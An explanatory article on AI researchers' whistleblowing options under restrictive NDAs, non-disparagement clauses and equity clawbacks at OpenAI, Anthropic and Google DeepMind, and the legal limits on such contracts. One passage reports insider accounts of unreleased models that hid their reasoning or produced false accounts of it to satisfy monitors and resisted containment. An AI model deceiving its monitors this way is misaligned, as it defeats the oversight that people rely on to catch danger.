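# Whistleblowing and exit options for AI researchers under restrictive contracts and threats of litigation

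## What can a researcher do who sees a danger inside an AI company?

Whistleblowing is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. In the AI industry, the insiders are mostly researchers and engineers at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A researcher who comes to think that a model or a decision is dangerous can argue, report, leave or go public, and some do several of these in turn. What they can safely do depends on their contracts, employment law and how much money they can afford to lose.

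### What insiders see

Most of the information needed to judge a frontier model is first available only inside the company, including safety test results, incident records and the behaviour of unreleased models. American regulators see little of it. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) noted that the United States had mostly not made pre-release evaluations, audits or incident reports compulsory. Several states, including California and New York, have since passed laws that require some reporting, but companies write the reports themselves and can leave things out. Bullock and Arnold also expect insiders to remain useful no matter how good official oversight becomes. They compare AI to the securities market, which the government supervises closely, but where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has still awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

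*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story from November 2026, gives some idea of how much information about possible dangers stays inside AI companies. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, which researchers had found difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning, or produced a false account of it that satisfied the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed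 work on a recent model for security reasons.

An outsider can't tell whether the alarmed researchers or their calmer colleagues have read the evidence correctly, because the sources are anonymous and only the companies have the test results that would settle the question.

### What keeps them quiet

Researchers usually work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to share confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it rests entirely on public facts. Much of a researcher's pay may come as shares or share-like units earned over several years. The part already earned is called vested equity, and employees normally expect to keep it when they leave. In 2024, however, OpenAI made departing staff choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company, and one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign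 with nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Companies have some secrets worth keeping. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method is one example, since a rival who learns it gets the benefit without the expense. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, accept that a law written too broadly might let a disgruntled employee give important technical secrets to a competitor.

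Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm that an employer imposes because someone made a report. Few employers will name the report as their reason, so the employee has to show that the stated reason is a pretext. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. It is about as hard for an outsider to rule retaliation out.

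### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of this kind of choice. A member of an organisation that is going wrong can leave (exit) or try to change it through complaint, argument or protest (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slow to leave, which gives voice time to work. A complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who might leave, but once that person has left, the organisation has one fewer critic inside it.

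The threat of exit should be strong in an AI laboratory, because few people have the skills and rival companies want to hire them. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure on the companies works partly because they fear that staff will come to see their employer as the villain, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. This is an advocate's reading, though it fits Hirschman's theory well. Loyalty may be unusually strong too. Someone who joined a company because it promised to be more careful than its rivals has a reason to stay and argue for change that an employee of an ordinary software firm doesn't have. The danger is that the most worried people eventually give up and leave, and colleagues who worry less then make the decisions.

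Hirschman at first treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, whereas voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay he called this good economic reasoning for normal times, but said that the protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had made him reconsider voice. He also acknowledged that exit can require sacrifices for reasons other than loyalty. It often does for AI researchers, who give up their unvested equity when they leave. An NDA normally continues to bind after the job ends, so a researcher who resigns may lose the chance to object inside the company and still have no right to object outside it.

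### The available routes

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible recipients of a disclosure into three levels: the employer, a government body, and the public, meaning anyone outside the company and the relevant agencies, including the press. The table below divides these levels more finely and adds resignation, with or without a warning. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation, such as METR, that examines a company's models or safety practices with the company's permission.

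| Route | Who hears the concern | What the researcher puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it with a manager or the board | People who can change the decision, and perhaps the people who made it | Promotion, access to projects, good relations with the team; possibly the job |
| Use an internal hotline | Compliance or legal staff, sometimes directors | Anonymity, if only a few people could have known the facts; then the same as above |
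| Speak to an authorised third-party evaluator | The evaluator's staff, and through them the company or the readers of a published review | The job, and a claim for breach of the NDA, if the conversation goes beyond what the company authorised |
| Report to a regulator or legislator | Agency officials, a member of a legislature or committee staff | The job and legal fees, especially if no statute covers the report |
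| Go to the press | A journalist, then everyone, including competitors | The job, a lawsuit over the NDA or trade secrets, and future employment |
| Resign quietly | Managers and perhaps a few colleagues | Salary, unvested equity and any influence inside the company |
| Resign publicly | The public, legislators and former colleagues | The same, plus a lawsuit or lost equity if a contract restricts criticism |
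| Act with colleagues | Management, or the public if the group publishes | Each member's job and equity, though the company finds it harder to single one person out |

Internal routes seem to carry the least risk for the researcher, and the companies advertise them. In its safety framework, for example, xAI promises that employees can report noncompliance anonymously and with protection from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, scored the framework at 75% for its "speak-up culture" but found it lacking in detail. The score applies to a written promise and doesn't show how xAI treats people who report.

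Some employees expect trouble even where the promise exists. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee predicted that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another thought that contacting journalists anonymously might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel if one existed. Wilson and colleagues give a few quotations and no counts, so it is unclear how widely staff share these views.

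Legislators have lately become more willing to listen. After the Axios story, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. His party had just won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs promising investigations of technology companies, including on AI. An invitation to speak is useful to a researcher, but it doesn't by itself protect the researcher's job.

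The case for acting with colleagues comes partly from aviation. After the death of Joshua Dean, who had reported problems at Boeing, ten more of the company's employees went public with concerns. Wilson and colleagues argue that each of the Boeing whistleblowers had seen particular hazards, but they did not know of one another, so they could not put together the whole story and the company could dismiss them one at a time. Researchers in separate teams at an AI company could easily be in the same position, each with one worrying test result.

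### Confidential, protected, affordable

People tend to confuse three questions: whether the information is confidential, whether the law protects disclosing it, and whether the researcher can afford to find out in court.

Whether information is confidential depends on both the contract and trade-secret law. Wilson and colleagues think that a company's safety process could count as a trade secret if it gives the company a competitive edge, but that a result of that process, such as a finding of substantial risk, may well not. An NDA can still cover the finding, because contracts often define confidential information more broadly than trade-secret law does.

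A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not punish because its content, recipient and manner meet a statute's conditions. An employee who shares a confidential test report may be protected if it goes to the right agency but not if it goes to a newspaper. Avoiding confidential material does not guarantee safety either, because a non-disparagement clause can cover even a mild opinion about well-known facts. One employee in the survey knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements. That belief may have been mistaken, because a court may decline to enforce a contract that forbids a report protected by statute.

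But somebody has to be willing to go to court. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can silence an employee even if the lawsuit would fail, because the employee has to decide before any judge has ruled. Cases can also take years. A federal investigation prompted by John Barnett, another Boeing whistleblower, took nearly four years, and three more passed before he gave sworn testimony. A researcher with savings and an offer from another company can perhaps wait that long, but one with a mortgage, or a visa that depends on the job, may not be able to, however strong the legal case. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that protection from retaliation could make people significantly more likely to report wrongdoing, and suggests that the authorities should ideally enforce it proactively, which would take some of the burden off the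 employee.

### Dangerous but lawful

Most whistleblower statutes protect reports of lawbreaking, but many of the harms AI researchers fear break no existing law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case. In a routine safety test, a company finds that a little effort to bypass its new model's safeguards is enough to get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Competitors are close behind. The company adds safeguards that its own employees think anyone could easily circumvent, misrepresents the test results in public and otherwise ignores the danger. An employee then reports the results confidentially to an appropriate government agency, and the company fires the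 employee. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law, so they doubt that the employee would have any remedy under the law as it stood in mid-2025.

In that story, the company is probably most legally vulnerable because of its misleading public statements. If it had said nothing about its tests, the model would be just as dangerous, but the employee would have less to report. Wilson and colleagues find the same weakness in a complaint that OpenAI employees brought to the SEC in 2024, which treated broken safety commitments as a fraud on investors. Under that theory, employees would have no protection if their company had never made any safety commitments.

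The gap is narrower for some workers. New York protects some reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety, and California has added protection for certain frontier-developer staff who warn of catastrophic risks. Federal employees may also report dangers. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public-sector workers generally have stronger protection than private-sector ones, and private companies build most of the large models. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of dangers as well as violations at AI companies. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November 2026.

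Laws that protect warnings of danger often require a "substantial and specific danger", meaning a serious, concrete harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law. A faulty aircraft part fits that description much more easily than a model that might one day deceive its overseers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that this is because nobody can say in advance exactly what the harm will be or when it will come, and experts differ widely about how likely it is. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. This would let researchers report dangers of uncertain likelihood, but it would also protect more mistaken warnings and expose more confidential material.

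Bullock and Arnold consider the narrower standard a sensible limit but concede that it will probably exclude fears of highly speculative harms. Much depends on how sure a researcher must be to get legal protection. The people who spoke to Axios knew the internal debates and still disagreed about whether the problem was fixable, and under a strict standard an employer could cite that disagreement against any of them.

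## What do AI companies' contracts stop researchers from saying?

Researchers at AI companies agree at several points to limits on what they can say. When they join, they sign an employment contract and usually a confidentiality agreement. When the company grants them equity, they accept further terms about when they can keep it and sell it. When they leave, the company may give them more papers to sign. If it has dismissed them, or if they threaten to sue, it may offer them a settlement with its own conditions. The timing matters because a candidate loses fairly little by turning down a job offer, whereas someone who is leaving may have years of pay tied up in the company's shares.

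### The terms

Employees normally sign an NDA when they start the job, and its definition of confidential information can be very broad. In the exit agreement that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff, the definition included trade secrets, computer programs, policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and even "philosophies". The employee could not reveal any of it without the chief operating officer's written consent. Read literally, this would stop a former researcher from telling anyone that a safety team had lost half its members, even though this wouldn't help a rival build anything. A company that discovers a breach can ask a court for damages and for an injunction, which is an order to stop.

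A non-disparagement clause can appear in any of these documents. A former OpenAI employee who now works at METR wrote that the clause matters only for criticism based on public information, because an NDA already rules out criticism based on what someone saw inside the company. This was in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post co-written by Adam Scholl on the web forum LessWrong.

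Some companies also forbid signatories to reveal the agreement itself, so outsiders can't tell whether a former employee has no complaints or has promised not to voice them. Scholl and his co-authors worried about this because several people who had left OpenAI now held senior posts in AI policy and safety evaluation. One commenter replied that people in such posts tend not to criticise particular companies anyway, to avoid looking partisan, but still thought it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely.

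A clawback lets the company cancel or take back equity or pay that someone has already earned. This power often comes from the equity documents, which staff accept long before they think about leaving. A company can also let people keep their equity but stop them from selling it. Former Google employees can sell their shares whenever the stock market is open, but shares in a private company don't trade on an exchange, so their owners mostly have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale usually held on the company's terms. The METR employee wrote that OpenAI held only occasional sales, and that it had refused to let staff donate their equity or give it to a colleague in the meantime.

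A non-compete bars a former employee from joining a rival for a set time. In Britain, an employer can also put someone who has resigned on "garden leave", which means they stay at home on full pay and can't join a rival until their notice period ends. They are still an employee during that time, so any ban on criticism by current staff still applies. Both terms also weaken the threat of exit, which Hirschman thought gave complaints their force. A company has less to fear from a resignation if the researcher can't work for a competitor until their knowledge is out of date.

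OpenAI's exit agreement made the employee liable for damages for breaching certain duties, including "non-competition." But its paragraphs on confidentiality and conduct contained no promise to stay away from competitors, so the word may be left over from a template. California also generally refuses to enforce such promises.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI employees often earned most of their pay in equity, which they held as units in a separate company called Aestas. When someone resigned in 2024, OpenAI told them by letter that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The letter cited the contract under which OpenAI had granted the units, so the employee had already accepted this condition, perhaps without much thought.

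A release of claims normally means giving up the right to sue over the job. OpenAI's release included claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. It also required the employee never to make disparaging or derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no exception for true statements or warnings about safety. The employee had to keep the terms secret permanently from everyone except close family and professional advisers, and was liable if one of them disclosed the terms. OpenAI paid nothing new in return and only let the employee keep the units they had already earned.

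Employees who broke the agreement would owe OpenAI damages with no upper limit. OpenAI could also take back their equity and recover its legal costs. Any dispute would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a judge or jury, an arrangement known as forced arbitration.

The papers did allow employees to give information to any state or federal agency, though employees gave up any money that an agency might win on their behalf. Employees also kept any rights that the law doesn't let people sign away, including the right to organise with colleagues. Whistleblowers from OpenAI nevertheless complained to the SEC in July 2024 that the company's NDAs broke federal whistleblower law.

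Some early accounts made the terms sound broader than they are in the published text. Scholl and his co-authors understood the agreement to forbid any action that might damage OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the relevant paragraph was only meant to stop people from taking the company's business relationships, and the authors added a note admitting that he might be right. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, that even acknowledging the NDA would violate it. The published release forbids disclosure of its terms but does not mention disclosure of its existence. The difference is small in practice, because admitting to having signed a non-disparagement clause would reveal one of the terms. Piper later published three versions of the papers, and their wording may differ on this point.

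### How the threat to equity became public

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI on LessWrong in April 2024, after two years there working on governance and forecasting. He didn't mention the exit papers at first, but on 11 May he confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement and that the equity he had given up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, reports press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. Kokotajlo explained that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

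He may not have been the only former employee not bound by the clause. Scholl and his co-authors named three others who were not subject to it, either because they hadn't signed or because OpenAI had never asked them to.

In her first report for Vox, published on 17 May, Piper described the lifetime ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity. According to AIWI, she later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it.

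On 22 May Piper published a second report, this time with the documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, employees had seven days to sign the exit papers, although the letter about the units gave them 60. One employee asked for another week to study them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing could affect their equity. The representative added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Piper that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

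After one former employee refused to sign the papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning him that it might cancel his units and instead told him that, unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still have owned equity worth a great deal on paper, but he might have had no way to sell it. Altman's statement about never clawing back equity could therefore be true without reassuring him much.

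The documents also cast doubt on the claim that OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the clawback terms. In April 2023, Altman signed incorporation papers containing those terms for the company that held the equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, since people sign long documents without reading every clause. But when Vox asked how the terms got into the papers without his knowledge, OpenAI didn't directly answer.

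Vox found several threats to use these powers. Neither its report nor AIWI's case study describes an instance in which OpenAI carried one out.

| Power in OpenAI's documents | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Cancel vested units if the leaver doesn't sign within 60 days | OpenAI threatened this in letters and emails, but said that it had never cancelled any |
| Reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, at the company's sole discretion | None |
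| Decide who may sell units in a tender offer | OpenAI told one leaver that he would be ineligible unless he signed; no reported exclusion |
| Take back equity and claim damages from someone who signs and then criticises the company | None |

OpenAI perhaps had little need to go further, since most of the former employees gave in to the pressure. But not everyone who stayed quiet afterwards did so because of money. The METR employee, who had signed, could not recall worrying about financial penalties and had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. The employee cared more about keeping a reputation for honouring agreements, so that AI companies would continue to share confidential information.

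After the second report, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. In a memo on 23 May, it told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

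It is hard to tell how many people were covered. Scholl and his co-authors estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but knew of only five who had publicly said they had been released. They based the estimate on an incomplete list of former staff, and several of the people they first singled out turned out never to have signed. Someone's silence also doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to release them, because many people do not want to discuss an old contract in public.

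OpenAI was less clear about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but OpenAI didn't promise anything to someone who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. Piper urged OpenAI to rule out excluding people on those grounds.

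### Anthropic's severance agreements

The OpenAI story led people to ask about other companies. In July 2024, after a public discussion of Anthropic's severance terms, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had since decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June.

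Severance pay is money a company offers on top of what an employee has earned. Someone who refuses the conditions loses the extra money, which may hurt, particularly after a dismissal, but keeps everything they already own. People leaving OpenAI, by contrast, could lose several years' pay. But a ban on criticism limits what the public learns equally in both cases, and the public learns even less if the person may not mention the ban. In a follow-up, McCandlish said he was not claiming that Anthropic had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

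According to AIWI, Anthropic also promised not to enforce the old agreements against people who raised safety concerns. That promise may not protect a former employee who criticises the company's politics or how it treats its staff. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 in its AI Safety Index for stating explicitly that neither NDAs nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had disclosed no such protection and scored 0.

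### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google's score gave little indication that some of its British employees had signed a clause against criticising the company. The clause became public on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month for similar reasons, published the clause on X. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and contained no exemption for protected disclosures.

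According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch said he had already raised the clause internally, in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing had changed. Google's executives responded publicly only after the two former employees had spoken out, though the company may have begun revising its contracts before then.

Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of staff joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several criticised the clause and others posted a "1984" emoji. The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and spoke to two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared action by the company. According to NDTV's summary of the story, one of them said that disclosures by insiders are often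 the only way the public learns about the technology's harms.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses" from its terms for new hires. Google also said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility, and that staff could take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

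New employees are therefore free to criticise Google once they leave, but the change doesn't lift restrictions while they work there. Existing employees still have the lifetime clause in their contracts, and IBTimes UK noted that Google had not said whether it would amend those contracts. British law voids such a clause insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure, but plenty of public criticism doesn't qualify as one. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and thought that, if it couldn't, the clause was there "to basically intimidate people".

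### Why a promise not to enforce isn't enough

DeepMind staff want Google to delete the clause from every contract. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the dispute, also distinguishes between removing a term from a signed agreement and assuring people that the company doesn't intend to use it.

A company's intentions can change if it gets new managers or owners, or if a former employee says something far more damaging than anyone had in mind when the company made the promise. A court might enforce the promise, but the former employee would have to find a lawyer and prove what the company had promised. At Google, an executive gave the assurance internally, and someone who left years ago may not have a copy.

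The wording mattered when OpenAI tried to release its former staff from their agreements. In some emails, the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while in others it said that it was releasing the recipient from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision. (A non-solicitation provision bars former employees from recruiting their old colleagues or approaching the company's clients.) A release is firmer than a statement of intent, but one former employee from 2017 noticed that his email had lifted the ban on criticism and not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he thought he couldn't tell anyone that he was free to speak. He asked the human resources department for permission and got it, but others may not have thought to ask.

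Under OpenAI's exit agreement, only a document signed by both sides could change the terms, so the METR employee, who had received a promise in an informal email, was unsure of its legal status.

Google may have practical reasons for moving slowly. Changing existing contracts could require a new signature from each employee, and the company may want to check its terms country by country. But if it doesn't intend to use the clause against departing employees, it would lose very little by deleting it. Researchers could then rely on their contracts instead of having to judge how far to trust an executive's message.

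### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have strong reasons to protect some information. The most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in the weights and in how the company guards them. Even a list of training methods that failed could save a competitor months of work. Some safety findings are also dangerous to disclose. For example, a full account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack would be useful to an attacker.

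Companies also need their staff to argue frankly. Researchers who expect their internal messages to appear in a newspaper will probably write fewer of them and may keep their most serious doubts to themselves, so even well-meant leaks could make a company less safe. Spider's Web, which is broadly sympathetic to the DeepMind staff, adds that criticising an employer doesn't make someone an impartial judge of it. An employee may misjudge a risk, know only part of the business context, or simply dislike a decision that the company is entitled to make.

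All this justifies an NDA that covers weights, training methods, security arrangements and dangerous test details, and probably some protection for internal discussions. A definition of confidential information that includes staffing, contract provisions and "philosophies" is much harder to justify. The wider the definition, the more it lets the company hide facts that embarrass it but would be of no use to a thief or a competitor.

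The same argument partly supports non-compete terms and paid notice periods. Departing researchers still remember sensitive information after they return their laptops, and a delay of a few months gives that information time to lose its value. Much of the burden of this delay falls on the researcher, which is a reason for the company to pay for it and keep it short. The argument gives no reason to restrict what the researcher says about public matters in the meantime.

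The need for secrecy doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause, because an NDA already covers confidential facts and the clause adds only a ban on criticism based on public ones. The best argument for such a clause is that it protects the company's reputation. A company might dismiss someone for good reasons that it can't discuss without exposing private information about that person or other staff. If the former employee calls the dismissal unfair, the company can't easily answer, so it might reasonably offer extra money for a promise not to discuss the dismissal. But that promise doesn't have to cover the company's safety record, last for life or be kept secret. A company may want to keep the size of a settlement confidential so that the next person doesn't demand the same, but it can do that without hiding that someone has agreed not to criticise it.

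A clawback limited to people who steal secrets would also serve a legitimate purpose. OpenAI's terms went much further, since people could face a clawback just for declining to sign. Private companies have ordinary business reasons to control when their shares are sold and who buys them, but excluding a seller because of their opinions doesn't protect any secret.

NDAs are the hardest case because they have the best justification and may also be the biggest obstacle to warnings. The METR employee listed confidentiality agreements first among the forces that discourage safety-related criticism, followed by the companies' informal power and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. Companies can, for example, become less willing to collaborate or make life harder for a critic's former colleagues. Even if every AI company deleted its non-disparagement clauses, NDAs would still stop a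 researcher from publishing a worrying test result.

The same comment passed on an idea for a partial remedy. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development when a model reaches a certain capability level, and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. The public would learn that insiders disputed a safety promise without seeing the secret evidence. The scheme would work only if companies agreed to publish embarrassing corrections, and readers could not easily check whether an anonymous objector was right.

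## Can those contracts be enforced, and what would a lawsuit cost?

Some restrictions in a contract may be unenforceable. American judges tend not to let a company use an NDA to stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, and a few statutes and regulations set more specific limits on terms that restrict what people can say. Each rule covers only certain people, information and recipients, and relying on one in court can be expensive.

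### Talking to the SEC

The most direct federal limit is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which eCFR publishes as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. An exception for some information about the legal representation of a client mainly affects lawyers.

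A company can break this rule without suing anyone. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, imposing a silencing agreement is a violation in itself, whether or not it ever silences someone. The SEC has applied the rule to several kinds of paperwork:

- The engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a restrictive confidentiality agreement in the first case of this kind, according to KKC's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by the law firm that represented the whistleblower.
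- A broker-dealer settled in 2021 over a compliance manual that, as JD Supra reported, barred staff from contacting any regulator without prior approval from inside the firm.
- Another employer would give separation pay only to people who attested that they had filed no complaint with a federal agency. Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart* describes the SEC's objection to this.

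The rule also applies to private companies, which include several frontier developers. Cooley PubCo's *What does it mean to impede a whistleblower's ability to communicate* describes a settled case against David Hansen, co-founder of the private technology company NS8. The SEC alleged that he restricted an employee's access to NS8's computer systems after the employee raised a possible securities violation. Some lawyers think the SEC exceeded its powers by writing a rule that applies to any "person", but the National Law Review reports that a federal court in New York rejected this argument.

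The rule doesn't protect a researcher who talks to a journalist or an outside evaluator. It also doesn't clearly cover a warning that a model is dangerous, unless the company has also misled investors. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, cites SEC officials as saying that the agency can seek penalties and court orders about a company's future behaviour but can't reverse a dismissal.

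Much also depends on whether the SEC chooses to act. In fiscal 2024 it brought 11 cases against people and companies for impeding whistleblowers, the most in any year since the programme began in 2011. Its largest penalty for this is $18 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) lists violations of the whistleblower rules among the types of case "notably absent" from the fiscal 2025 results. The SEC's overall enforcement has fallen too. In *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions*, Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller (2026) counted 67 actions in the six months to March 2026, down from 201 in the same months a year earlier. The rule was still in force in June 2026, and a later SEC chair could use it again, but a researcher can't count on that.

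### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post (2024) published the news that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. It had obtained a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, who then chaired the SEC. According to KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the complainants' lawyers, the letter alleged four defects:

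- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret the agreements that contained these violations.
- Employees had to give up the money that Congress meant whistleblowers to receive.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report.

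Two of the allegations closely resemble practices the SEC had already punished. The broker-dealer's manual had also required prior approval, and according to JD Supra, earlier cases targeted severance agreements that waived whistleblower awards. The exit papers Vox published support the allegation about money but fit less well with the one about consent, because they expressly let former staff give information to government agencies. But the complaint also covered other agreements, and the consent requirement may have come from one of those.

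OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately reply to questions, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI maintained that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Luskin (2025) wrote in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the company claimed to have corrected the agreements.

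In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for OpenAI's revised contracts and a list of every SEC investigation of the company since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. The answers about those employee requests would show whether the consent requirement had ever stopped a report or was only badly drafted.

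If Morrison Foerster's account is right, the SEC brought no case against OpenAI under the whistleblower rules in the year to September 2025, so the allegations remain untested. The agency may have looked into the complaint and dropped it. Its enforcement division reported closing or otherwise not pursuing 1,095 investigations that year, and it doesn't usually announce such decisions.

### Trade secrets told in confidence

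The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court when someone takes or reveals their secrets, but Congress added an exception for people who report wrongdoing. Section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, *Economic espionage*) protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They may also include the secret in a court filing if it is under seal, so that the public can't read it.

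The exception covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers have to mention it in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy that mentions it. An employer can still sue an employee who never got this notice, but it can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages that courts add for deliberate wrongdoing.

Suppose a researcher believes the company lied to investors about a safety test, and the test method is a trade secret. She can explain the method to her lawyer, who can pass it to the SEC. If she thinks instead that the company has behaved lawfully but recklessly, she has no "suspected violation of law" to report, and the exception may not apply. The exception doesn't mention journalists, nonprofit groups or foreign regulators. It gives immunity only under trade-secret law, so a company could still claim she broke her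 contract. A court might well reject that claim if allowing it would defeat the purpose of the exception, but she would have to make that argument.

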